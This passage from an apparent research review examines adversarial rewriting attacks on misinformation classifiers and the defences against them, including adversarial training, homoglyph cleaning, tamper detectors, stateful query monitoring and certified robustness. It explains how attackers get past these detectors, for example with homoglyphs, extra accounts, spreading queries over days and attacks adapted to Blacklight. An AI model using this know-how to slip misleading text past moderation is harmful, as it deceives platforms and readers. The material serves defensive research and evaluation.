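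The students were given a lenient definition of equivalence, under which a rewrite had to keep the fundamental idea, whatever its wording, style or level of detail. A claim weakened by "reportedly" could easily pass this test. The competition's raters applied a stricter rule and had to treat a changed year as a changed meaning, so their results are not directly comparable with the students'.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that narrower questions may help. AtomEval's separate checks of each detail in a claim mostly agreed with human experts. In the tests of the label-only attack LBA, GPT-4o and the volunteers recognised the original label of short film reviews at similar rates. But GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different rewrites, so the tests don't show whether they would agree on individual texts. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and may be better judges.

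Many researchers still use neither people nor language models to check whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning. In the main experiments on SEP-Attack, for instance, Liu and colleagues limited how much each text could change and counted an attack as a success whenever it changed the classifier's decision within that limit.

### Whether readers notice the changes

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about short film and service reviews, some of which had been altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Participants first labelled each review positive or negative. They gave the correct label to 72% of the altered reviews and 89% of the unaltered ones. Since they mislabelled 28% of the altered reviews but also 11% of the unaltered ones, the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the errors on altered reviews.

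Results varied widely by attack. Participants correctly labelled 86% of TextFooler's rewrites, 71% of BERT-ATTACK's and 55% of BAE's, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When they saw the two versions side by side and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 4, the scores followed the same order, at 2.47, 2.07 and 1.70. On BODEGA's news articles, TextFooler's rewrites had the lowest BLEURT scores of the three. This contrast is another reason not to rank attacks by automatic similarity alone, although the texts are too different for a direct test of BLEURT. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced their sample across different amounts of rewording, up to 40% of the words, so it may not reflect what each attack typically produces.

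Participants suspected a computer of altering 60% of the rewrites and 21% of the unaltered reviews. They had read in the questionnaire beforehand that some texts were altered, a warning that social network users don't get. They suspected 87% of the rewrites whose meaning they found unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear, which is close to the rate for unaltered reviews. An attacker who picks the clearest of several successful rewrites might therefore arouse little suspicion.

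Automatic checks were again a poor substitute for human readers. Participants who saw both versions reported new grammatical errors in 41% of the rewrites, while an automatic grammar checker found errors in 18%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks because they considered odd spellings easy to spot. The competition gives little reason to doubt this. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that homoglyphs can "deceive the annotator's eye", but the organisers had highlighted every difference for the raters, who could hardly have missed them. The 99% for SINAI shows only that people could still understand the text. The organisers acknowledge that readers may refuse to engage with a message that has strangely shaped letters, which the competition did not measure.

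### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Researchers disagree about whether noticeable changes should count against an attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* requires that people can't easily detect the change. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so such rewrites are useful mainly for training more robust models. Dyrmishi and colleagues object to noticeable changes because fake news has to convince people, and they will distrust an article that looks machine-made.

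Part of the disagreement is about what an attack should hide. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates visual imperceptibility, where readers don't see the change, from semantic imperceptibility, where the meaning stays the same. If "homes" is replaced with "houses", a reader comparing the two versions can see the change, but a reader who has only the new version has no reason to suspect one.

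Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. They collected security-related tasks and built a simple rule-based attack meant to imitate real ones. From this point of view, a propagandist needs a message that people can read and the filter lets through, and odd spelling doesn't matter much.

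People do use altered spellings, such as "le$bean" on TikTok. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) collected more than 600,000 of them from human-written text and used them in an attack that, on average, fooled BERT 83% of the time and RoBERTa 91%.

How much visible tampering weakens an attack probably depends on the kind of writing the attacker is imitating. A disguised word that may pass for slang or a joke in a casual post could reveal the deception in a fake news article. Neither side has tested this directly, which would require measuring whether people believe or share the altered text, not just whether they can read it or suspect that a computer was involved.

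## Defences tested by experiment

A platform can try to stop adversarial rewriting by training its classifier on rewritten texts, cleaning each text before classifying it, looking for signs of tampering, or restricting and monitoring queries. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compares defences for text classifiers on four measures: accuracy on unaltered texts, accuracy under attack, the attack's success rate, and the average number of queries it needs. Accuracy on unaltered texts matters most to honest users, because a classifier that reacts to unusual wording will also block more of their posts. Tests on misinformation often omit this measure.

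### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the texts a classifier learns from. The InCrediblAE competition included a test of it. Przybyła and colleagues prepared the RoBERTa victim classifier in three steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa on the ordinary training texts, going through them once.
2. They attacked those texts with BERT-ATTACK and kept the rewrites that fooled the classifier. To save computing, they attacked only 6,000 of the 60,235 news articles.
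3. They trained the classifier once more, on the original texts and the successful rewrites together.

The table compares the BODEGA scores of four attacks against ordinary BERT and against this RoBERTa classifier.

| Attack | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.60 → 0.38 | 0.43 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.37 |
| OpenFact | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
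| TextTrojaners | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.62 → 0.45 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.71 → 0.65 |
| SINAI (homoglyphs) | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.82 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.17 |

BERT-ATTACK, which had supplied the training examples, lost more than half of its score on propaganda and more than a third on news. OpenFact, the winning entry, lost much less. It still fooled RoBERTa on 93% of the propaganda sentences, compared with 97% when attacking BERT. TextTrojaners fooled RoBERTa on 97% of them, but its average number of queries rose from 4,097 to 10,287, and the semantic similarity of its rewrites fell from 0.71 to 0.55. The competition set no query limit, so its results don't show how much the need for extra queries would hinder an attacker who had a limit.

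On fact checking, RoBERTa was no harder to fool with word replacements than BERT, and TextTrojaners needed only 499 queries against it, compared with 1,391 against BERT. RoBERTa's adversarial training examples may be part of the reason. BERT-ATTACK sometimes changes a fact, such as the year of *Hannah and Her Sisters*, which it changed from 1986 to 1987. Adding such a rewrite to the training set with its original label trains the classifier to accept the wrong year.

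The competition can't show how much of the change came from the adversarial training, because the victim classifier also changed from BERT to RoBERTa. SINAI's results suggest that the choice of model matters. Its homoglyphs fooled BERT on 97% of the fact-checking texts and RoBERTa on 50%, although the training used BERT-ATTACK's examples, which replace words and contain no homoglyphs. On news articles, the same attack succeeded more often against RoBERTa (41%) than against BERT (27%). The organisers would have needed to test a RoBERTa classifier without adversarial training to separate the two effects. They also didn't report the new classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts, so its error rate for honest users is unknown.

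Adversarial training does not have to reduce accuracy. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, the best defence against TextFooler was FreeLB++, which trains the classifier on small changes to the numbers that represent words, instead of on rewritten texts. FreeLB++ also improved accuracy on unaltered texts, though the tests used film reviews and news items sorted by topic, not misinformation.

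Recent work on misinformation tries to keep the training examples up to date. In *RADAR*, over several rounds, a language model rewrites fake news and a detector tries to catch it. After each attempt, the rewriting model gets a written critique pointing out the suspicious passages. The detector generally improved from round to round, and some early evidence suggests that it also improved against an attacker it had not trained with. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) presents AdSent, which looks for the emotional tones that most mislead a detector and trains the detector to withstand them.

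Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *CogniDir*, deal with misleading comments that an attacker posts below a news article. They use three types, which distort facts, confuse the logic or manipulate emotions, and they adjust the mix after each round of training. For each type, they measure the detector's accuracy a and the typical probability q that it gives to the correct answer. These give a vulnerability score

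s = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

Each type's share of the next round's comments is then (s + 1) divided by the sum of (s + 1) over all three types. If a is 0.9 and q is 0.8 for two types, and a is 0.6 and q is 0.5 for the third, the third and weakest type would get 38% of the comments, slightly more than an equal share of 33%. Tong and colleagues report F-scores up to 17.9% higher than those of competing methods. However, they tested the method on the same three types of comment they used in training, and an attacker could invent another.

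Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that current defences mainly cover "localized and predefined attacks". They found several defences against rewrites that change an article's style, but none against misinformation tailored to a particular reader. The best way to attack an adversarially trained classifier is therefore to use a kind of rewrite that its training left out.

### Cleaning the text

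Homoglyphs are a natural target for cleaning because a program can change them back before the text reaches the classifier. Standard Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same character to one form, is not enough. It turns a decorative Gothic T into an ordinary T, but it doesn't merge characters that only look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a" (*Stringalign*, 2026). Unicode publishes separate lists of these "confusables".

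*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, uses a table of this kind. It replaces look-alike letters, converts curly quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. This takes almost no time. Its developers first cleaned both the training and incoming texts, but cleaning only the incoming ones worked better. The training texts contained adversarial examples, and cleaning removed what the classifier could have learned from them.

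This cleaning could lead the classifier to misjudge posts by honest users who write in other languages, although the published posts would not change. Accents distinguish words in Spanish and French, and Persian spelling uses an invisible character. A table that replaced Cyrillic letters everywhere would garble the classifier's copy of a Russian post, so a platform would have to identify the language first.

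An attacker can switch to changes that the cleaning doesn't undo. A table can't turn every digit 1 into the letter l without damaging dates, and collapsing repeated spaces doesn't remove a single space inside a word, which is one of the changes TurQUaz uses. Ordinary misspellings and synonyms would also survive cleaning. Still, cleaning could considerably hinder attacks on fact checking, where homoglyphs are one of the few methods that reliably keep a short claim intact.

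### Simplifying the text

Successful rewrites by *CAMOUFLAGE* were longer and harder to read than the original claims, so its developers tried simplifying them before passing them to the fact-checking system. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the facts, use direct language and remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after simplification. The last column gives the change in reading ease. Higher scores mean easier text, and the original claims averaged 64.

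| System | Success without simplification | Success with simplification | Relative reduction | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.4% | 10.6% | 65% | 40 → 53 |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 20.8% | 48% | 40 → 53 |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% | 40% | 43 → 56 |
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 10.4% | 48% | 43 → 55 |

These reductions probably overstate the protection. The developers simplified only rewrites that had already fooled each system. Systems that search the web and use a language model don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these rewrites might have failed on a second attempt even without simplification. Resubmitting them unchanged would have shown how many, but the paper describes no such check.

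CAMOUFLAGE also found its rewrites by querying a system without the simplifier. If the system included it, CAMOUFLAGE could use its ten queries to look for a rewrite that survived simplification, so its success rate could well be higher than the table shows.

The experiment's results do not include accuracy on simplified versions of unaltered claims, where the defence could do harm. If an honest user writes "The senator reportedly took the money" and the simplifier removes "reportedly", the system will check a stronger claim than the user made. Reporters and scientists hedge for good reason, so they might be among the users the system misjudges most. The platform would also have to pay for an extra language-model call on every claim.

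### Detecting altered texts

Instead of repairing a text, a platform can look for signs that someone has tampered with it and send suspicious texts to a moderator. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three detectors that do this by changing the text slightly and watching how the classifier responds:

- **WDR** removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's scores change. If an attacker has put in a word to mislead the classifier, removing it tends to move the score back. A second classifier learns to recognise the resulting pattern.
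- **FGWS** replaces rare words with common synonyms, because attacks often bring in unusual words. If this lowers the score for the predicted class by more than 0.05, FGWS reports an attack.
- **UAPAD** adds a fixed disturbance, chosen to mislead the classifier on many different texts, to the classifier's input. Adversarial examples often lie close to the boundary between two decisions, so their labels change more easily.

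WDR takes the most computation because it runs the classifier once per word, which could mean several hundred runs for a long news article.

On news items sorted by topic, where PWWS had altered half of the texts, the detectors were right 89% to 94% of the time. They did worse on film reviews, with accuracy as low as 56% in one case. Far fewer than half of the posts on a platform would be adversarial, so false alarms matter more there than in this test. Rusert's figures for unaltered news items imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 10% to 20% of them. If one post in 100 were adversarial, and a detector caught all of these but also flagged 10% of the rest, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

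RedHerring is an attack meant to make moderators stop trusting the detector. It adds words that trigger false alarms but leave the classifier's decision correct. It reduced the accuracy of the detectors WDR and UAPAD by 39 percentage points on average, and that of FGWS by 62. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, because RedHerring rejects any word that would mislead them. Three annotators, who saw each text with the classifier's and the detector's outputs, agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of the texts altered by another attack, PWWS, and 87% of the unaltered texts.

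These alarms may not count as false, since a program had altered the texts, but they would still waste moderators' time. In Rusert's set-up, only posts that pass the classifier reach the detector, so an attacker could send moderators many harmless posts with odd words in them. If the platform then turned the detector off, the attacker could go back to ordinary adversarial examples. However, RedHerring needs the scores from both the classifier and the detector, which platforms don't normally provide.

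Rusert also tried two remedies. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped little, raising its accuracy against new ones from 11% to 16% in the best-defended case. A simpler remedy ignores the detector's alarm when the classifier's confidence is above about 90%, because ordinary attacks tend to leave it lower. This raised the accuracy of FGWS on RedHerring texts from 35% to 83%, but reduced the share of PWWS rewrites it caught from 97% to 89%. The rewrite of the "Despite" sentence would still cause an alarm, because the classifier accepted it with only 55% confidence. An attacker who knew the rule could keep editing until the classifier gave the wrong answer with high confidence, but this would take more queries.

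### Restricting queries and hiding scores

After the competition, Przybyła and colleagues recommended limiting access to the classifier as the first barrier, because the best attacks had used so many queries. A limit stops some attacks designed without one in mind, such as BERT-ATTACK on long articles, but TREPAT, which was designed to use few queries, can still succeed. Hiding the classifier's scores is also only a partial defence, because attackers can work from the labels alone or use surrogate models. Hiding scores has little effect on honest users, whereas a strict posting limit mainly affects people who post a lot.

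A platform or service that has to return scores can make them less useful to attackers. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds random variation inside the model, which misleads an attacker who ranks words by importance. The ranking takes as many queries as before, but the attacker then tries replacements in the wrong places and needs many more queries to succeed. On news topics, the defence kept accuracy on unaltered texts within 1% of the original model's. An attacker could counter the defence by submitting each version several times and averaging the scores. If the variation is independent each time, four submissions halve its effect but use four times as many queries. An attacker who doesn't rank words would be less affected.

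### Watching for near-duplicate queries

Most attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same text, so a platform could look for this pattern instead of judging each version separately. The idea comes from image classification. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a defence that remembers each account's recent queries:

1. A neural network E turns every image into a short list of numbers. Its training gives similar lists to images that look alike, even if one is a slightly rotated copy of the other.
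2. For each new query x, the system finds the k most similar queries from the same account, x₁ to x_k, and computes the average distance

   d(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

3. If d(x) falls below a threshold, the system reports an attack and cancels the account, either at once or after a random delay that hides which query gave the attacker away.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order. They measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would use up, and assumed that creating each new account requires some resource, such as a valid phone number. They pointed out that the defence can't detect an attacker who prepares the attack on a surrogate model and submits only the finished result.

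An attacker with several accounts can defeat this defence. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six image attacks against it in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. The attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and needed between 2 and 21 accounts. The defence averaged across 50 neighbours, so each account could make about 50 queries before it was banned. If a text version worked the same way, an attacker with a budget of 50 queries per text might never set it off. BERT-ATTACK, which averages 80 queries per propaganda sentence and 648 per news article, would need about 2 and 13 accounts respectively. Using fewer neighbours would catch attackers sooner, but Feng and colleagues note that it would also cause many more false alarms.

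*Blacklight* (2020) removes the advantage of extra accounts by comparing each query with queries from all accounts. It cuts an image into overlapping segments, converts each segment into a number with a one-way function, and keeps 50 of these numbers as a fingerprint. If enough of them match a stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query but doesn't ban the account, because a ban would punish false alarms harshly and attackers could open new accounts anyway. On images of handwritten digits, it detected each of five attacks after an average of 2 to 19 queries, depending on the attack.

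Blacklight's developers suggest clearing the stored fingerprints about once a day to save space. An attacker could then evade detection by submitting one version per day, but the developers estimated that even the fastest successful image attack would take about three years at that rate. Text attacks often need far fewer queries, so waiting might be practical for propaganda on a long-running issue.

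Fingerprints of this kind were used on text before images, to find copied source code and spam. On a social network, though, many honest people post nearly the same text, such as a headline, a petition or a popular joke. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that comparing individual queries can flag harmless ones that happen to be similar. Keeping a separate store for each account avoids most of these false alarms, but it could still flag an author who rewords a wrongly blocked post, because that author's queries would look just like an attacker's.

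Feng and colleagues included a small test on text. TextFooler succeeded on all 100 texts against an unprotected BERT classifier, but on none against one protected by Blacklight. When they adapted the attack to avoid submitting versions that were too similar, its success rate rose to 78%. The adapted attack changed 20% of the words on average, and they describe no check of whether the meaning survived. Blacklight may have forced the attacker to damage the text, even though it didn't stop most of the attacks from changing the classifier's decision.

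Larger rewrites are a more natural response for attackers who use language models. CAMOUFLAGE rewrites the whole claim each time, so its attempts may have too little wording in common for a system that matches wording to link them. A system that compares meaning would be more likely to link them, but it would also link honest posts about the same event.

### Testing against an informed attacker

Blacklight's history shows why researchers have to test a defence against attackers who know about it. Feng and colleagues tried six attacks against Blacklight on small colour images, and all six failed completely in their standard form. Chen and colleagues had already invented query blinding, which adapts such attacks by disguising each query with a random transformation. With query blinding, one attack fooled the protected classifier 33% of the time and the other five at most 1%, so the defence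 still looked strong. Feng and colleagues then designed attacks that used Blacklight's rejections to learn how similar two queries could be without being rejected, and these succeeded between 81% and 99% of the time.

All three tests used the same classifier and defence. Standard attacks failed because their designers had not expected anyone to compare the queries, and query blinding failed because its random changes also spoiled the information that the attacks needed. Neither failure ruled out a better attack. Outsiders can often tell from a system's responses that it has a defence, so a platform can't count on keeping the defence secret. The platform can, however, keep a random key secret and change it if it leaks, so a fair test tells the attacker how the defence works but doesn't reveal the key.

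Adjusting the defence afterwards didn't help much. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's similarity threshold stricter, every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, while false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images. At a million queries a day, that increase would mean 9,000 wrongly rejected queries instead of 2,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) treats this trade-off between catching attackers and sparing honest users as a general property of such defences. The adapted attacks needed more queries, but at the prices of commercial image services this added only $1 to $18 per image.

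The competition came closest to this kind of test for misinformation classifiers. The teams could attack the adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier directly and found adversarial examples for nearly all the texts.

In 2026 Lee, Fang and Chang proposed an image defence that resists the attack by Feng and colleagues, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The defence first looks for similar queries, using random values that the attacker can't see. It then checks whether the classifier's scores for those queries depend on one another over time. This second check helps distinguish attacks from harmless similar queries, such as frames from a security camera, because an attacker chooses each query in response to the previous score. In their tests, the defence caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another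 leading method. But the attack by Feng and colleagues targets only the similarity check, so it doesn't fully test a defence that also examines the scores. On a text platform, the second check could also flag an honest author who revises a blocked post, since each new version responds to the last rejection.

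## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

Blacklight stopped six standard attacks, but researchers later designed attacks that succeeded against it. Any test that relies on attacks has this weakness, because a failed attack shows only that one method did not succeed within its budget. A mathematical proof, called a certificate, can rule out every adversarial example within a defined set of changes, such as all versions of a text with up to two words replaced. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test texts that it labels correctly and that have a certificate.

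### What a failed attack shows

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers that separate satirical from ordinary news. They gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a failure. Against an attack called Clare, their defended classifier kept its full accuracy of 93.2%, but only because every attempt timed out. An attacker with more time might have done much better.

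An attack can also fail because the classifier's erratic answers mislead it. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested a classifier that hides random words in copies of the text and averages its answers over them. The classifier resisted attacks best with a single copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. Most of its apparent robustness therefore came from erratic answers.

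The figure a platform would like to know is robust accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. An attack gives an upper limit on it, since a better attack could find more errors, and certified accuracy gives a lower limit:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) measured both limits for small neural networks that judged whether film reviews were positive. The attacker could replace any number of words with similar ones.

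| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly reworded reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Designed for certification | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The second network's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. For the third network, the limits are less than a percentage point apart, so even a perfect attack could lower accuracy by less than a point more than the one Jia and colleagues used. A text can lack a certificate even when no adversarial example exists, because the method of proof may be too crude to show that the text is safe.

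### Interval bound propagation

The reviews had a median of 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test one by one. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which works out the range of scores that all these versions could produce:

1. **Finding the range for each word.** The network represents every word as a list of numbers. For each number in the list, the method takes the smallest and largest value among the original word and its allowed replacements.
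2. **Passing the ranges through the network.** Suppose a layer computes z = 2a − b, where a lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.4. The smallest possible z is 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, and the largest is 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. The next layer starts from this range.
3. **Checking the final range.** If every score in it is on the correct side of the threshold, no combination of allowed replacements can change the decision.

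The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method ignores connections between numbers. If a later layer subtracted a from itself, the true result would always be 0, but the method would give a range from −0.3 to 0.3. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to keep both its ordinary error and its worst possible error small, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The method took five seconds to check 1,000 reviews that took over three hours to attack.

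*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to character replacements as well as synonyms. The technique works poorly on larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and were too wide to use with BERT.

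### Randomised smoothing with synonyms

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has an ordinary classifier label each one, and takes a vote. This does not require looking inside the network. If a rewrite produces mostly the same copies as the original text, it can change only a few of the votes.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, alter the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words. The certificate depends on how much a word's list overlaps with the lists of its synonyms. If q₁ to q_R are the smallest overlaps among the words of the text, an attacker who replaces R words can change any class's share of the vote by at most

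1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

The certificate requires the winning class to lead by more than twice this share, because the winning class could lose that much and the runner-up could gain it. With three replacements and an overlap of 95% for each, the share is at most 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, so the lead must exceed 0.285.

Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word at once. A guarantee is still possible because words in a small group of synonyms all have the same list, so swapping one for another leaves the vote unchanged. With BERT, their method reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on film reviews. An unprotected BERT classifier scored 91% on unaltered reviews but 20.1% under attack from TextFooler.

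The guarantee covers only replacements in the defender's table of synonyms. That table would probably not include BERT-ATTACK's change from "Despite" to "Given", and it certainly would not include misspellings or homoglyphs.

### The masking certificate

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe RanMASK, which needs no such table. It hides most of the words in each copy at random and trains the classifier to work with the rest. Its certificate covers any replacement of a limited number of words, including misspellings and nonsense.

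Take a text of h words. Each copy keeps k of them, and an attacker changes d. There are C(h, k) ways to choose which words to keep, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these, C(h − d, k) avoid all the changed words. The chance that a random copy includes at least one changed word is therefore

D = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

A copy that includes no changed word is identical whether it comes from the original or the rewrite, so the classifier gives it the same label. In the worst case, every other copy that voted for the winning class now votes against it, and the winner's share falls by D. If p is the winner's share on the original text, the decision is safe as long as

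p − D > 0.5

The table applies this to a 20-word sentence with two words kept and a 700-word article with 70 kept. In both cases, the winning class has 75% of the vote.

| Words changed | D, 20 words | Share left | D, 700 words | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.555 | 0.190 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.466 | 0.271 | 0.479 |

The certificate covers two changed words in each text, which is a tenth of the sentence but only 0.3% of the article. The number is the same for both because D depends almost entirely on the fraction of words that each copy keeps. Even if the classifier gave every copy of the article the same label, the certificate would cover only six changed words.

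Hiding more words raises this limit but leaves the classifier less text to judge by. If each copy kept only two of the article's 700 words, a 75% vote would certify 93 changes, but few classifiers could reach such a vote from two random words.

Zeng and colleagues use a version of the formula that can certify more changes. The winner can lose only votes it originally had, so they multiply D by β, the winner's share of the votes among copies that include a changed position. They estimate β from randomly chosen positions and find it close to p. In the 20-word example, three changes would then lower the winner's share by at most 0.75 × 0.284 = 0.213, leaving at least 0.537, so the certificate would cover a third word.

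But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. If the classifier relies on three particular words, nearly all the copies that include them may vote for the winner, so β for those words could be close to 1. The table above uses β = 1, which is safe for any choice of words.

With their estimated β, Zeng and colleagues certified the topic classification of more than half of a set of news items against changes to five words. This required hiding 90% of the words, and accuracy on unaltered items was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when they hid 40%. Hiding 90% did not work for judging whether short film reviews were positive, where accuracy fell to 49.6% because the few words that expressed an opinion were usually hidden.

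### Sampling error in the vote

A program could classify all 190 possible copies of the 20-word sentence, but the 700-word article has more than 10⁹⁷, which is too many to classify. Researchers therefore classify a random sample and calculate a lower limit for the winning label's share of all copies. Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 copies and a confidence level of 95%.

If 3,750 of the 5,000 copies vote for the winner, the lower limit is about 0.74. Changing two words in the article would still leave 0.74 − 0.19 = 0.55, so the certificate covers both changes. If 75 of 100 copies vote for the winner, the observed share is the same, but the lower limit is only about 0.67. Two changes would leave 0.48, so the certificate would cover only one. At this confidence level, the lower limit may be higher than the true share for up to one text in 20, so some certificates may be wrong.

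### Results on unreliable news

A masking certificate assumes that the rewrite has the same number of words as the original. Inserting one word near the beginning shifts everything after it, so the certificate no longer applies. CERT-ED solves this by deleting words from the copies instead of masking them. Its certificates cover inserted and deleted words as well as replacements. With two classes, a deletion rate of r and d edits, the condition is the same as before, with

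D = 1 − r^d

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on two collections relevant to misinformation. LUN contains reliable and unreliable news articles averaging 270 words, and SatNews contains satirical and ordinary news articles averaging 385 words. The table shows accuracy on unaltered articles, with the number of edits that the certificate covers for the median article in brackets. The last column shows the most edits that any certificate could cover at that deletion rate, calculated from the formula by assuming a unanimous vote.

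| Words deleted | LUN | SatNews | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 99.2% | 94.2% | – |
| 80% | 98.9% (3) | 95.6% (2) | 3 |
| 90% | 98.3% (6) | 93.2% (5) | 6 |
| 95% | 96.1% (10) | 92.1% (8) | 13 |
| 99% | 86.9% (19) | 85.8% (16) | 68 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, the median LUN certificate covers as many edits as the method allows, and accuracy is less than one percentage point below the ordinary classifier's. BeamAttack's most common successful rewrite changed a single word, so a certificate for six edits would rule out many of the rewrites such an attack finds, but not those TextFooler made in its fake-news test, which changed about a hundred words per article.

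Smoothing also helped against actual attacks. BERT-ATTACK reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 57.2% on LUN and 51.3% on SatNews, but reduced CERT-ED's only to 92.4% and 83.3%. These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, and the ten-minute time limit applied here too.

The bottom row of the table shows that these tasks have little to do with checking facts. Deleting 99% of the words leaves about three in an average LUN article, yet the classifier is still right 87% of the time. It must be recognising vocabulary that runs through the whole article. Huang and colleagues suggest that fake-news detection relies on such widespread features, whereas the tone of a review can depend on one adjective.

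For fact checking, a certificate of this kind can even be undesirable. Changing the year in the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters* made a true claim false. If a classifier labels the original correctly and has a certificate covering every one-word change, it must give the altered claim the same, now incorrect, label. Such a certificate therefore suits long texts in which no single word decides the label.

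### Work since 2025

Long texts have more words to spare, so a fixed deletion rate gives them weaker certificates than they could have. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text, so that copies of long texts keep a roughly constant number of words. If each copy of a 700-word article kept 27 words instead of 70, for example, the highest possible certificate would rise from 6 edits to about 17.

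On four datasets, including LUN, the number of edits covered rose by more than 50% on average, and accuracy was at most 2% lower than with a fixed rate. The paper also reports up to "30 orders of magnitude" more texts within the median certificate. On LUN, this corresponds to only about five more edits, because CERT-ED's figures imply that each edit multiplies the number of possible texts by nearly a million.

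Other researchers have started to adapt smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) creates its copies by hiding some words and replacing them with others of similar meaning, then takes the most common answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) deals with models that generate text instead of choosing a label. It sorts the generated answers into classes so that they can be counted as votes, but its guarantees cover only changes to images.

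The computation required is a serious obstacle for models of this size. The same paper reports that the guarantee usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input, and studies how it weakens with fewer. Even CERT-ED, which uses a much smaller model, classifies 1,000 copies to reach one decision and 4,000 more to certify it. A platform could calculate certificates only for a test set and skip them in daily use, but it would still need the vote for every post.

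*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to the models that rank search results, which could help protect the evidence search in a fact-checking system. It is designed for an attacker who changes relatively few words in a document to alter its ranking, a limit that does not apply to someone who plants an entirely new page.

### Rewrites outside the certificate

These certificates limit how many words may change or which replacements the attacker may use, and ordinary rephrasing quickly exceeds either limit. TREPAT's example about food prices needed six edits in an 11-word sentence. Moving a four-word phrase can count as four deletions and four insertions, even if the meaning stays the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the AdaptDel paper that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

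*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* tested RanMASK on news topics against MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases and whole sentences as well as single words. RanMASK's accuracy fell to 19.8%, and the attack needed only about 201 queries per text.

In systems that search for evidence, a certificate for the verdict stage covers only a limited number of edits to the claim and the retrieved evidence. If a reworded claim leads the search to different pages, the input to the verdict stage may change completely, in which case the certificate no longer applies.

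### Guarantees for any number of queries

A certificate guarantees that no rewrite within its limits is an adversarial example, so it holds however many queries the attacker makes, even if the attacker has trained on the classifier for months, copied it or obtained its parameters. If a flagged post has a certificate for six edits, an attacker would have to make at least seven to change the classifier's decision.

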